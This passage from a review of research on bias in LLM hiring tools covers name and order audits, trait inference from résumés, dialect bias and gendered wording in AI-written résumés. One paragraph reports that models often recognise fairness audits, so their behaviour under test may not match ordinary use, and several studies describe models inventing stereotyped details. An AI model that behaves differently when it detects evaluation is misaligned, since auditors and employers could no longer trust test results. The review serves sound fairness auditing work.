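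The study's design limits how far its results apply to real hiring tools. The models read short synthetic profiles in a structured data format, not full résumés. The posting gave the company, job title, location and date, but no requirements to judge the candidate against. The models had to answer in one word, and Gao and colleagues switched off the step-by-step reasoning that newer OpenAI models can do before answering. It is also unclear why GPT-oss-120b accepted 13% of candidates in the test of race but 45% in the test of sex, even though the instructions were the same.

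Gao and colleagues suggest that the reversal came from changes in post-training, when developers adjust a model's behavior after its general training. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and their evidence from before the reversal comes from a single model. Gaebler and colleagues and An and colleagues both found that GPT-3.5 favored women, contrary to Gao and colleagues' finding. The reversal is well supported for this one task, but the evidence is much weaker for how bias in LLMs has changed in general.

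### Choosing between candidates

Recruiters often choose between candidates instead of judging each one alone. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one under a man's name and one under a woman's. He then swapped the names and asked again. Across 70 professions, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and all 22 favored the woman overall. Stating each candidate's gender in the CV raised the figure to 58.9%. The preference disappeared when Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and alternated which label each sex received.

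The same models showed almost no preference when they scored the CVs one at a time. Women's average scores were very slightly higher, but no single model's difference was statistically significant. A forced choice can magnify a tiny difference, because a slight preference is enough to decide between two CVs that are about equally good. An employer that tested only the scores would have seen little reason to worry about the choices.

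The order of the résumés mattered more than the names. The models Rozado tested picked the first candidate 63.5% of the time. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found the opposite order effect. Four models compared pairs of résumés in which one candidate was better qualified, and all four chose the stronger candidate more often when that résumé came second. Two of them, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, chose the stronger candidate less than half the time when that résumé came first. In lists of four, the strongest candidate did best when listed last.

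Order effects harm all applicants equally when the order is random, so they are not discrimination in themselves. They could become discrimination if the employer sorts applications by something linked to a protected trait. An alphabetical list, for example, would put Maria Lopez after every Baker and before every Nguyen.

Roy and colleagues also tested names by submitting résumés for 14 jobs under 400 first names associated with five racial and ethnic groups in the US. Three models showed no significant differences between groups. Nemotron-3-Ultra showed 29 significant differences, including median scores of 78 for Hispanic men and 85 for South Asian women on the same orthopaedic surgeon's résumé. In a separate test of Indian surnames, none of the four models treated surnames from constitutionally protected castes and tribes differently overall, but individual scores sometimes differed widely.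 For example, GPT-OSS-120B gave one résumé 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. Roy and colleagues picked out this and other extreme cases afterwards, and the protected surname scored higher in some of them, so they are evidence of unstable scoring more than of caste bias.

The best evidence that a model can treat names alike comes from *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), which tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. For hiring, the study combined 12 base résumés with 40 names and asked for a rating from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision and a ranking of four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups across the three fields remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The racial gap in yes-or-no hiring decisions was 0.2 points, indistinguishable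 from zero.

To check whether their method could detect bias, Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial biases in the triage rankings. The method recovered the larger ones well, measuring a planted difference of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish differences of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. In hiring, they could rule out a ranking penalty for Black names of more than 0.052 places in a list of four. Black names were rated higher by 0.047 points out of 5, but this difference was not statistically significant after the correction. The study used only 12 base résumés, so it covers few kinds of candidate.

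| Audit | Models | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | 3 embedding models | Select the résumés most similar to a job description | White names favored in 85.1% of tests, but only 22.2% with equally common names |
| Gaebler and colleagues | 8, up to early 2024 | Rate real teaching applications from 1 to 5 | Women and minority candidates rated moderately higher |
| An and colleagues | GPT-3.5, later 5 models | Score about 361,000 random résumés from 0 to 100 | GPT-3.5: Black women +0.38, white women +0.22, Black men −0.30, compared with white men |
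| Gao and colleagues | 14, from 2023 to 2026 | Accept or reject 24,024 pairs | From +2.12 points for white names to 3.01 points for Black names |
| Rozado | 22 | Choose between two CVs | Women chosen 56.9% of the time, first-listed candidates 63.5% |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | 5 recent models | Rate, accept or rank | No group difference survived correction |
| Roy and colleagues | 4 | Score résumés for 14 jobs from 0 to 100 | US names: differences in one model, none detected in three |

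### Why the audits disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from real differences between models. In Gao and colleagues' study, Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap in favor of Black names. The bigger Llama-3.3-70B, which the same company released a few months later, had no significant gap, so an employer could not have predicted one model's result from the other's.

But the same model can also give different results in different tests. GPT-3.5 favored white names and men in Gao and colleagues' yes-or-no test. It rated women and minority candidates higher on real teaching applications, and in An and colleagues' test it favored women of both races and marked down Black men. GPT-3.5 was released in several versions, which might explain some of these differences but not all. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two résumé audits of the same version. One found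 extensive racial and gender bias, while the other found neither but did find discrimination by pregnancy status and political affiliation. The task, the documents and the wording of the prompt must matter as well as the model.

The result also depends on whether the model may declare a tie. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, and when they showed models the same résumé under four names from different racial groups, the models tied all four every time. The models also tied every set of identical résumés that differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood, so the ties were not specific to race. Rozado asked for one winner, so a model that finds no difference in qualifications must choose on some other basis, such as the name or the position on the page. Both designs are valid, but a forced choice is closer to filling a single interview slot than to applying a pass mark.

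Another difficulty is that models often detect an audit. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models what the four-name comparison was for, without suggesting any answers, 89% of the replies described a test of fairness or bias. Real applicants do not send four copies of the same résumé, so a model's behavior in such an obvious test may not carry over to ordinary use. Vohra and Ravikiran then mixed résumés of different quality and balanced the names across them, which cut the share of such replies to 2%, and models judging a single résumé never described a test of fairness or bias.

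Auditors can also produce a false gap by mistake. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's side tests, rewording the prompt seemed to lower Black candidates' scores by 0.32 points. This happened because they had assigned Black names to weaker résumés more often. When they compared candidates with the same résumé, the effect fell to 0.01 points. They reported the error in full, but readers of a less careful audit would have no way to notice such an error.

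#### Averages that hide opposite effects

An average can hide biases that run in opposite directions for different groups. An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 scored Black candidates only 0.07 points lower than white candidates overall. Compared with white men, however, Black women scored higher and Black men scored lower. An audit that looked at race and sex separately would have missed the lower scores for Black men.

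Differences between jobs can also cancel out in an average. In one *FAIRE* test, GPT-4o scored the same résumés with male or female signals added to the experience they described. The male versions scored 0.14 points higher than the female versions for business development and 0.12 higher for human resources, but 0.18 lower for chefs and 0.10 lower for engineers. Across all ten occupations, the average difference was less than 0.01 points. The differences for individual jobs are small and may be partly chance, but the average alone would not show whether any of them were real.

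Other audits found that bias also varies by job. *JobFair* (Wang and Wu, 2024) tested ten LLMs and found that seven were significantly biased against men in at least one industry, with the strongest bias in healthcare. In Rozado's study, the models chose the female candidate more often in professions with a larger share of women. An employer hiring nurses therefore learns little from an average across all professions.

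#### Random variation between runs

Some tools score the same résumé very differently from one run to the next. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, submitted identical résumés several times to the free versions of eight AI platforms. Some gave nearly the same score every time, but for one résumé, the standard deviation of the scores from the slower version of Gemini was 29.5% of their average. Webster calculates that with that much variation, a candidate with an average score of 75 could plausibly get anything from 53 to 97 on any one run.

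With that much noise, a small audit can find a gap that isn't there or miss a real one. Webster submitted each named résumé only three times per model, so his findings about particular groups are weak evidence. Random errors average out over thousands of pairs in a large audit, but an applicant usually gets only one score, which can still be off because of noise.

### Tools that look fair because they cannot judge

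A tool that gives every applicant 90 out of 100 will pass any paired-résumé audit. Webster calls this the "Illusion of Neutrality" and distinguishes it from ordinary unreliability, which is easy to catch by running a tool twice, because a tool that rates everyone alike appears both stable and fair.

Webster also submitted résumés for the wrong jobs. For a human resources manager vacancy, the fast version of ChatGPT gave 83 to a candidate with a human resources background, 61 to a call-center manager at a bank and 24 to a finance manager. The fast version of Grok, which had been one of the most consistent models in the earlier tests and had shown little bias, gave them 92, 92 and 89.

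Webster then applied for a finance director's job with two résumés from the service industry. One was well written but irrelevant. The other was full of financial terms in meaningless contexts, such as overhearing conversations about working capital. ChatGPT gave both very low scores. Grok scored the second much higher, which suggests it was matching keywords. The tools were free products in mid-2025, so the ranking of companies is out of date, but the test would work on any tool.

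Roy and colleagues provide newer evidence that the type of answer a model gives can affect whether an audit detects a difference. When they removed three required qualifications from each résumé, Nemotron-3-Ultra shortlisted the candidate less often in only 2 of 14 jobs, but its scores out of 100 fell in all 14. Nemotron was also the model whose scores differed by name, and an auditor who recorded only its yes-or-no decisions would probably have missed that difference.

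A null result, where the tool rates a résumé the same under either name, is hard to interpret without a second test. An auditor can change Maria's name to Mark and then, separately, remove four of her six years in accounts. A good tool's rating should stay the same after the first change but not after the second. If neither change affects the rating, the tool treats Maria and Mark equally but fails to take their experience into account.

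### What the audits mean for a grounded tool

None of these studies compared the same model with and without a grounding rule, so they do not measure whether grounding reduces a gap. It might when a model first writes a summary and invents details that fit a stereotype. But the audits show that gaps can appear even when there is nothing for grounding to correct. In Gao and colleagues' test, the model's entire output was "yes" or "no", so it contained no statement about the candidate to check against the supplied facts. Grounding would not have hidden the name either, since the candidate supplied it.

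A grounding rule also does not determine which group benefits. With the same profiles and instructions, switching from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o-mini changed a 2.12-point advantage for white names into a 0.61-point advantage for Black names. A vendor could cause a similar reversal by updating its model, even if its prompt and privacy notice stayed the same, and last year's audit would cover only the old model.

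A finding of no bias also applies only to the setup tested. Vohra and Ravikiran warn that finding a model unbiased in one format does not show that it is unbiased in others. In Rozado's tests, for example, models scored men and women almost equally but chose women more often. An employer that uses a model to rank applicants needs to audit the rankings, using its own job descriptions, its own prompt and the model it currently runs.

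## What does a résumé reveal once the name is removed?

Maria Lopez's résumé without her name still shows that she is a bookkeeper with a three-year career gap and was treasurer of a women's rowing club. It may also list Spanish among her languages. A reader could guess her sex and ethnicity from these details. Recoverability is how accurately someone can infer a protected trait from a document that does not state it.

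A model's ability to infer a trait from a résumé does not harm anyone by itself. A model could infer that Maria is a woman and still score her exactly as it would score a man. It could also deduct points for rowing clubs without inferring anything about her. Researchers have much better evidence on whether models can infer traits than on whether those inferences change their decisions.

### The Singapore study

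In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed test with recent models. They collected 100 job advertisements in Singapore, covering 20 occupations, and excluded any that required a particular language or ethnicity. For each job, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a neutral résumé with a few deliberate weaknesses, such as slightly too little experience, so that scores could rise as well as fall.

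The researchers then made 40 versions of each résumé, five for each of eight groups: men and women who were Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian (the study's term for white). Each version had an added section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. In one version, a Chinese man speaks English and Mandarin, leads the hardware team of a robotics club, helps repair electronics as a volunteer and builds computers. In another, a Malay woman speaks English and Malay, belongs to a debating society, does administrative work for women's weekend classes at a mosque and follows Islamic content creators. None of the 4,000 versions includes a name, and all versions for the same job have the same work history and education.

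Eighteen models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, judged the résumés in two settings:

- **Head-to-head choice:** The model compared one version with the neutral résumé for the same job and picked the stronger candidate or declared a tie. A tie counted as half a win. A model that ignored the added details would give every group a win rate of 50%.
- **Score and shortlist:** The model scored each résumé separately from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often each group reached the top score for a job. A model that ignored the details would give all 41 résumés for a job the same score, so every group would reach the top every time.

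### How well the models inferred ethnicity and sex

In a separate test, Tan and colleagues asked models to guess each candidate's ethnicity and sex. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which penalises both wrong guesses and missed cases. For Malay candidates, it works like this:

precision = correct "Malay" guesses ÷ all "Malay" guesses

recall = correct "Malay" guesses ÷ all Malay candidates

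F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose 100 candidates are Malay and the model labels 90 people as Malay, 81 of them correctly. Precision is 0.90, recall is 0.81 and F1 is 0.85. The overall score is the average across groups, and a perfect score is 1.

The models scored between 0.925 and 0.997 for ethnicity and between 0.911 and 0.980 for sex. When 32 working professionals in Singapore did the same task on a sample of the résumés, they scored 1.00 for ethnicity and 0.96 for sex.

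To find out which details gave the candidates away, the researchers removed them one type at a time. These are the results for Gemini 3 Flash:

| Details left in the résumé | F1 for ethnicity | F1 for sex |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.130 | 0.472 |
| Languages | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.474 |
| Languages, activities | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.774 |
| Languages, activities, volunteering | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.861 |
| All four | 0.972 | 0.980 |

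Languages alone revealed ethnicity but not sex, which the model inferred from activities, volunteering and hobbies. The gradual rise for sex is an example of weak proxies combining into a strong one.

The order of removal limits what the table can show. Languages always went last, so the test shows that they are enough to reveal ethnicity, but not whether deleting them would hide it. A candidate who volunteers at a mosque or plays in an Indian orchestra reveals a lot about their background without listing any languages. Hobbies went first, which may partly explain why activities look more informative.

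With all four types of detail removed, the model could barely recover either trait. A model that gave everyone the same ethnicity would score 0.10, and tossing a coin for sex would score about 0.50. The design made this result inevitable, because the added details were the only difference between the versions. Without them, the "Malay woman" and the "Chinese man" had identical résumés. An employer therefore can't use this result to judge whether deleting hobbies and languages from a real résumé would hide the candidate's sex or ethnicity.

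### How the added details changed the decisions

When a résumé with the added details competed against a neutral one without them, the details usually helped, but some groups gained more than others. For the 50 jobs in gender-balanced occupations, the average win rate against the neutral résumé was 64.8% for Chinese candidates, 60.8% for Caucasian candidates, 59.3% for Malay candidates and 58.0% for Indian candidates.

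Across all jobs, the gap between the highest and lowest of the eight groups averaged 6.5 percentage points in the head-to-head setting and 6.3 points in the shortlist setting. Some gap among eight groups would appear by chance. The models' tendency to put the groups in a similar order is stronger evidence, because the probability of that much agreement by chance is below one in 100 million.

Chinese men ranked highest in both settings, with an average rank of 1.32 out of 8 head-to-head and 2.25 for shortlisting. Indian candidates did worst head-to-head, and Malay women ranked lowest for shortlisting. Men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups when the models scored résumés separately, but only among Chinese and Caucasian candidates in head-to-head choices.

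A gap of a few points matters more when few candidates reach the top score. With Mistral Small 3.2, groups reached it 67.2% of the time on average, and the gap between the best and worst groups was 8.5 points, so the impact ratio was at least 0.87. With Qwen3-8B, the average was only 11.1% and the gap was 3.6 points, so the ratio was at most 0.76. If an employer shortlisted only the top scorers, Qwen3-8B would fall below the four-fifths threshold despite its smaller gap, and Mistral Small 3.2 would not. With rates as low as Qwen3-8B's, however, chance could explain part of the difference.

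Averaged over both settings, the gap ranged from 3.1 points for Llama 4 Maverick to 12 points for Gemma 3 12B. Larger models were not consistently fairer.

#### Asking for a rationale

An employer might hope that a model will judge more carefully if it has to explain itself. Tan and colleagues ran every test twice, once asking only for the verdict or score and once asking for two or three sentences of explanation before it.

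| Measure | Without rationale | With rationale | Models that improved | Models that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-to-head: gap between groups | 6.5 points | 7.2 points | 9 | 9 |
| Head-to-head: distance from a 50% win rate | 10 points | 11 points | 6 | 12 |
| Shortlist: gap between groups | 6.3 points | 7.2 points | 8 | 10 |
| Shortlist: distance from a 100% top-score rate | 70 points | 76 points | 9 | 9 |

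All four averages got slightly worse, but the models were split and none of the changes had a statistically consistent direction. Asking for a rationale is therefore not a reliable safeguard, though the evidence that it makes bias worse is weak. Requiring grounded reasons would not rule out these gaps either, since a model could still cite a true statement such as "speaks Mandarin".

### Were the added details irrelevant to the job?

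The study's ideal results assume that the added details are irrelevant to the job. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that some might be relevant. A robotics club, for example, could indicate technical interest. They reply that the ranking of the ethnic groups was much the same in male-dominated, female-dominated and balanced occupations, so a better fit with particular jobs is unlikely to explain everything.

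That reply does not cover details that would help a candidate in almost any job. In the study's published list of activities, seven of the ten entries for Chinese candidates include a leadership title or rank, such as captain, president or sergeant. Three of the Caucasian entries do, not counting the lead in a school musical, compared with one of the Indian entries and none of the Malay entries. This is close to the order in which the models ranked the groups. A model that rewarded leadership could produce a similar ranking without inferring anyone's ethnicity.

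A smaller test avoids this problem. The researchers removed everything except the line listing languages and reran the head-to-head comparison on 98 jobs with four of the smaller models. The Chinese version had the highest win rate with all four. The gap between the best and worst groups was 0.8 points for Mistral Small 3.2 and 13.3 points for GPT-5-mini.

This is good evidence that a stated language can change a decision even when the advertisement does not list it, but weaker evidence that the models were reacting to ethnicity. About three-quarters of Singapore's residents are Chinese, so a model might treat Mandarin as useful for dealing with customers and colleagues. A Malay applicant would lose out either way, but the reason affects whether the employer could defend the result.

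The researchers deliberately chose stereotyped details, but real people fit stereotypes less neatly. Many Chinese women in Singapore presumably build computers, for example. Tan and colleagues therefore describe the gaps as a measure of how vulnerable the models are to obvious cues, not as real-world rates of discrimination. Subtler cues may have no effect, as with the hobbies and neighborhoods in Vohra and Ravikiran's audit.

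### What real résumés reveal

Real résumés contain many cues that the Singapore résumés lacked, including differences in career history and writing style. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, studied 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight US technology firms, along with each applicant's self-reported sex. Men and women often apply for different jobs, which would make an applicant's sex too easy to guess. The researchers therefore paired each man's résumé with that of a woman who had the same level of degree, a similar field of study and skills, and about the same experience. This left 348,000 résumés.

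They then trained models to tell men's résumés from women's and measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a model will rank a randomly chosen man and woman in the correct order. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. With nothing removed, a simple model based on word frequencies scored 0.85. Removing names, email addresses and links reduced this to 0.78, and removing gendered words such as "waitress" reduced it to 0.75.

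Removing hobbies as well made almost no difference. In the Singapore study, by contrast, hobbies raised the F1 score for sex from 0.861 to 0.980. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but real applicants' hobbies are probably less stereotyped than the ones the Singapore researchers chose.

BigBird, a more advanced model that uses context, scored 0.82 on résumés without names, gendered words or hobbies. Some of the words it relied on are obvious, such as "ballet" and "Wellesley" (a women's college) for women and "forklift" for men. Others are matters of style. Women's résumés were more likely to contain "collaboratively", and men's "aggressively". BigBird still scored 0.78 after the researchers deleted the 2,000 most predictive terms, so its performance didn't depend on a small group of words.

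Parasurama and Sedoc trained these models specifically to detect sex, so their results show only that the résumés contain that information. A hiring model might never use it, but they warn that a screening model trained on a biased recruiter's decisions would learn to use it, as seems to have happened at Amazon.

Other studies of real résumés confirm that men and women write differently. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analysed 6.7 million Chinese résumés and found that women tended to write shorter résumés with longer sentences and a more varied vocabulary. Madera and colleagues (2025) compared agentic words, such as "assertive" and "confident", with communal ones, which fit stereotypes of women as caring and cooperative, in more than 2,500 résumés posted on the job site Indeed. According to WIAReport's *“Communal”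 Language on Women’s Resumes May Be Preventing Their Success* (2024), the research suggests that the wording of women's résumés may keep them from being hired in male-dominated fields. An earlier conference abstract by the same team, *Different Jobs or Different Words?* (Ng, Zajac and colleagues, 2018), reported that both the applicant's sex and the type of job affected how much of this language appeared. Some of the difference between men's and women's résumés may thus reflect the work they do.

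A model that rates assertive wording more highly could mark women down without inferring their sex. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, tested this by asking models to estimate salaries for 300 résumés. They kept each résumé's name and pronouns the same but varied the descriptions between male-coded words, such as "decisive", and female-coded ones, such as "empathetic". The male-coded wording raised the estimate for all four models in both recruiter roles.

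Names and wording together produced a modest gap of 1% to 3% in the main experiment. Some of the wording might also be relevant to pay, since a "technical lead" and a "people manager" do different jobs. The models in the main experiment included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, which are now old.

All this research concerns candidates' own words, but many people now get help from an LLM, which can add gender traces of its own. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) found this in German-language text.

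### Universities, disability awards and dialect

Some studies change a single cue, which makes it easier to see what the model is reacting to.

#### Universities

Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*, replaced the universities on real résumés with Ivy League universities, historically Black colleges, women's colleges or lesser-known institutions. Twelve models then rated, from 1 to 10, how well each résumé matched a job. Changing the candidate's name had little or no effect on the later GPT and Llama models, but changing the university still affected some of them. In Llama 3.1, the share of occupations with an educational bias rose from 20% to 40%.

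The 40% figure makes the bias sound larger than it is, because Iso and colleagues counted an occupation as biased if their statistical model found any influence at all. On average, Llama 3.1 scored graduates of women's colleges at most 0.03 points lower than Ivy League graduates, and graduates of historically Black colleges up to 0.03 points higher. GPT-4o showed almost no difference. Larger effects in individual occupations could have cancelled out in these averages, but none of these results resembles the penalty for women's colleges in Amazon's tool. All twelve models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

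#### Disability awards

The best-known study of disability cues is now mainly of historical interest. In *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to rank a graduate student's CV against the same CV with four disability-related items added: a leadership award, a scholarship, a panel appearance and a membership. The longer CV was stronger, but GPT-4 ranked it first in only 15 of 60 trials. Results varied by disability. In ten trials each, the version mentioning autism never came first, the one mentioning deafness came first once, and the one mentioning blindness came first five times. Adding awards unrelated to disability did not lower the ranking.

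GPT-4's explanations show how far grounding could have helped. In one, it described the CV that mentioned autism as having less emphasis on leadership, even though that CV had an extra leadership award. A support check might have caught this error. In another, it listed mental health advocacy as a drawback because it "may not be directly relevant" to a technical role. A support check would probably pass this, since it is an opinion about a fact.

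The study used one CV, one job and ten trials per disability, so its exact figures are unreliable. In *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025) found that models consistently favored candidates who said they had no disability over equally qualified candidates who disclosed one or declined to answer. This newer evidence is less direct because the candidates were asked directly about disability, so it doesn't show whether newer models also penalize an award.

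#### Dialect

Dialect is the cue with the strongest recent evidence of affecting judgements. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann et al., 2024) found that models suggested less prestigious jobs for people who wrote in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar.

Newer models still react to dialect. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 15 short personal introductions, each written in both standard American English and African American English with the same content. The models answered yes or no to questions such as whether the writer was hireable. On average, they answered "yes" on hireability 30.5 percentage points less often for the African American English versions. All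 19 models showed this gap, and it was statistically significant for 14 of them. The average gap for professional tone was 77.4 points.

These gaps are many times larger than those in the Singapore study. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that models' bias against tweets in African American English grew when the models compared two tweets directly. An employer could argue that some jobs require standard written English, but that would not justify marking someone down for a warehouse job. Dialect bias probably matters less for résumés, which usually consist of short, formal phrases, than for cover letters, written test answers and interview transcripts.

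Törnberg also tested names, using short biographies that were identical except for the first name. All 19 models rated people with Black names slightly more hireable than people with white names, by 3.1 points on average. He suggests that developers have corrected for names, which are easy to audit, but not for dialect. If so, deleting the name from a Black applicant's cover letter could remove a cue that slightly raises these models' ratings while leaving in the dialect that greatly lowers them.

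## Does AI describe candidates differently when it works from the same facts?

The way an AI model writes a candidate's résumé, summary or reference can disadvantage them before anyone scores the application. Grounding should help more here than in scoring, because someone can check the statements the model writes. If Maria Lopez and Mark supply the same career history, a grounded model cannot give her a shorter one, but it can still include different facts about each of them or describe the same facts in different words.

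### Invented details that differ by group

A model given little information about a person fills the gaps with details that seem typical, and these can depend on the person's name. Wan and colleagues (2023) had models write reference letters and varied the name and gender label. *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, 2024), the registered plan for a later experiment, cites this work as evidence that models can write heavily biased letters.

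In *The Silicon Ceiling*, Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2024) had GPT write whole résumés. Women's résumés listed jobs with less experience. Asian and Hispanic candidates' résumés had "immigrant" markers, including non-native English and education or work outside the US.

*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) found that résumés written by ChatGPT portrayed women as younger and less experienced than men, although US Census data show no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce. Stanford University (2025) reports that this happened even when the résumés started from the same information, and that older men received higher ratings.

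A strict grounding rule would prevent most of these inventions. If Maria said she had worked in accounts for six years, a support check should reject a résumé that gives her three years or describes her English as non-native. The check works less well when the source is vague. If Maria left out her dates, a lenient checker might accept "early-career bookkeeper" as a reasonable inference, and a model could make that inference more often for women.

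These experiments used older models, but newer ones also invent details when nothing stops them, as Takano found with Claude Fable 5.

### The German study

Leininger and colleagues tested the effect of changing only the candidate's name. They took 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching service, each containing a real person's multiple-choice answers about skills, working style and job preferences. They paired each profile with the same 40 names (ten German male, ten German female, ten Turkish male and ten Turkish female), which produced 1,200 résumés per model. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and three sizes of Qwen 3.

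The researchers then tried to remove every obvious sign of gender. They deleted names and personal details, and merged the masculine and feminine forms of German job titles. For example, *Berater* and *Beraterin* (male and female consultant) both became *Berater*, while *Kaufmann* and *Kauffrau* (salesman and saleswoman) became "Kauf-mann/-frau".

Finally, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict from word frequencies whether the model had written each résumé for a man or a woman. They tested it on profiles left out of its training data, so it could not succeed by memorising a particular person's skills.

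They measured success by accuracy and by AUC, the same metric as Parasurama and Sedoc's AUROC. Guessing scores an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

| Model | Accuracy for gender | AUC for gender | AUC for ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.5% | 0.900 | 0.499 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.7% | 0.915 | 0.540 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 67.0% | 0.754 | 0.503 |

The classifier could usually identify the résumés the models had written for women, but it could hardly distinguish résumés written for people with German names from those written for people with Turkish names. The highest AUC for ethnicity was only 0.579, from the largest Qwen model.

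#### The "Fachkraft" example

The classifier needed only about five words on average for GPT-4o-mini and seven for Gemini. The most reliable was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral German word for a specialist, which indicated a woman in all three models' résumés. The merged word "Fach-mann/-frau", which also means specialist, indicated a man in GPT-4o-mini's résumés, as did *Profi*, short for "professional", in Gemini's.

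The pattern in GPT-4o-mini's output probably arose because the model wrote *Fachmann* for men but usually wrote *Fachkraft* for women instead of the less common *Fachfrau*. If so, merging *Fachmann* with *Fachfrau* would not remove the pattern, because the model rarely used *Fachfrau*.

*Fachkraft* and *Fachmann* describe the same skills, so a support check would pass both. The difference also doesn't fit the usual stereotypes. Leininger and colleagues compared the full résumés with established lists of agentic and communal words and found no consistent gender pattern across the models. Résumés for men and women were also about the same length.

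The AUC values for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini are higher than the 0.75 to 0.82 that Parasurama and Sedoc got from real résumés without names and gendered words. But AI-written résumés may not reveal more in general, because each model in the German study wrote 1,200 résumés from only 30 profiles, so a single habit of wording could appear hundreds of times.

As with candidates' own résumés, recoverable gender is not in itself evidence of a discriminatory decision, a point that Leininger and colleagues also make.

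#### Why it is not a strict test of grounding

The prompt instructed the models to make realistic assumptions about missing details instead of inserting placeholders. The résumé format had sections for work experience and education, but the profiles contained no employers, institutions or dates. Some of the telltale words may therefore come from passages the models invented.

A grounded model would still have to choose a word to describe a specialist. But the study does not show how often it would choose a different word for women, or whether the classifier would do as well on text containing only supplied facts.

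### Separating the writer from the screener

*Automating inequality?*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in November 2026, covers both résumé writing and screening. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the researchers had six models write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, an average of 60 per model for each occupation. They randomly assigned gender in the prompts. The plan that Elass registered in 2024 has three versions, which describe the job seeker to the model as a woman, as a man, or without mentioning gender.

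After the researchers removed direct references to gender, a classifier still identified the intended gender with 81% accuracy. That is close to the 82.5% for GPT-4o-mini in German, so German grammar alone does not explain why the classifier can identify gender.

A woman's AI-written résumé could score lower for two reasons. The model that wrote it may have given her weaker content, or the model that screened it may mark down the same content when it knows the candidate is a woman. Separating these explanations takes two comparisons:

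writing effect = score of text written for a man − score of text written for a woman, with the screener told nothing about gender

screening effect = score when told the candidate is a man − score when told she is a woman, for the same text

Suppose the writing effect is 2 points and the screening effect is 3. If the two add up, a woman who uses AI to write her résumé and is then screened by AI loses 5 points. Restricting the writing AI to facts she supplies could reduce the 2-point writing effect, but wouldn't change the screening effect.

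The PNAS researchers designed their experiments to separate differences in the writing from differences in the later evaluation. Elass, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) reported early results in a seminar abstract with the same title as the registered plan. In those results, the bias against women increased when models both wrote and screened the applications.

#### An average near zero

The early abstract described discrimination against women in general, but in the published results the average gap in screening scores was close to zero. Women scored lower in some male-dominated occupations and higher in some female-dominated ones, so the differences largely cancelled out.

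In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), AI professor Carlos Carrasco Farré suggests that this explains why earlier studies contradicted each other. An audit of mostly engineering jobs would find bias against women, and one of mostly nursing jobs would find bias against men. This probably explains some of the disagreement among the name audits, but not all of it, since GPT-3.5 gave different results in tests that each covered a broad range of jobs.

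The differences are small even in the most segregated occupations, at about 2.7% of the score, but they can still matter at a cutoff. In occupations where fewer than 10% of workers are women, a female candidate's chance of passing the first screen was 4.8 percentage points lower than a male candidate's. How serious that gap is depends on how many people pass. If 50% of men pass, then 45.2% of women do, an impact ratio of 0.90. If only 20% of men pass, the same gap means that 15.2% of women do, and the ratio falls to 0.76, below the four-fifths threshold.

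The average gap in recommended salary was 1.6%, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. This is far smaller than the real gender pay gap.

#### What more detail changed

The most useful result on grounding comes from tests that gave the models more specific information about education and experience. According to Bot Mutiny, this reduced some gender differences in what the models wrote but did not eliminate every difference in how they assessed the candidates.

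This fits the case for grounding, since a full work history leaves a model fewer gaps to fill. But the evidence is indirect, because giving a model more facts is different from forbidding it to add its own. Takano's tests showed that a model given a complete résumé can still embellish it.

The results also varied by model, and stating a candidate's gender did not always have the same effect as signalling it with a name. The experiments were in English and based on the US labour market. They did not follow real applicants, so they cannot show how many people missed out on a job because of these gaps.

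### When the candidate supplies different words

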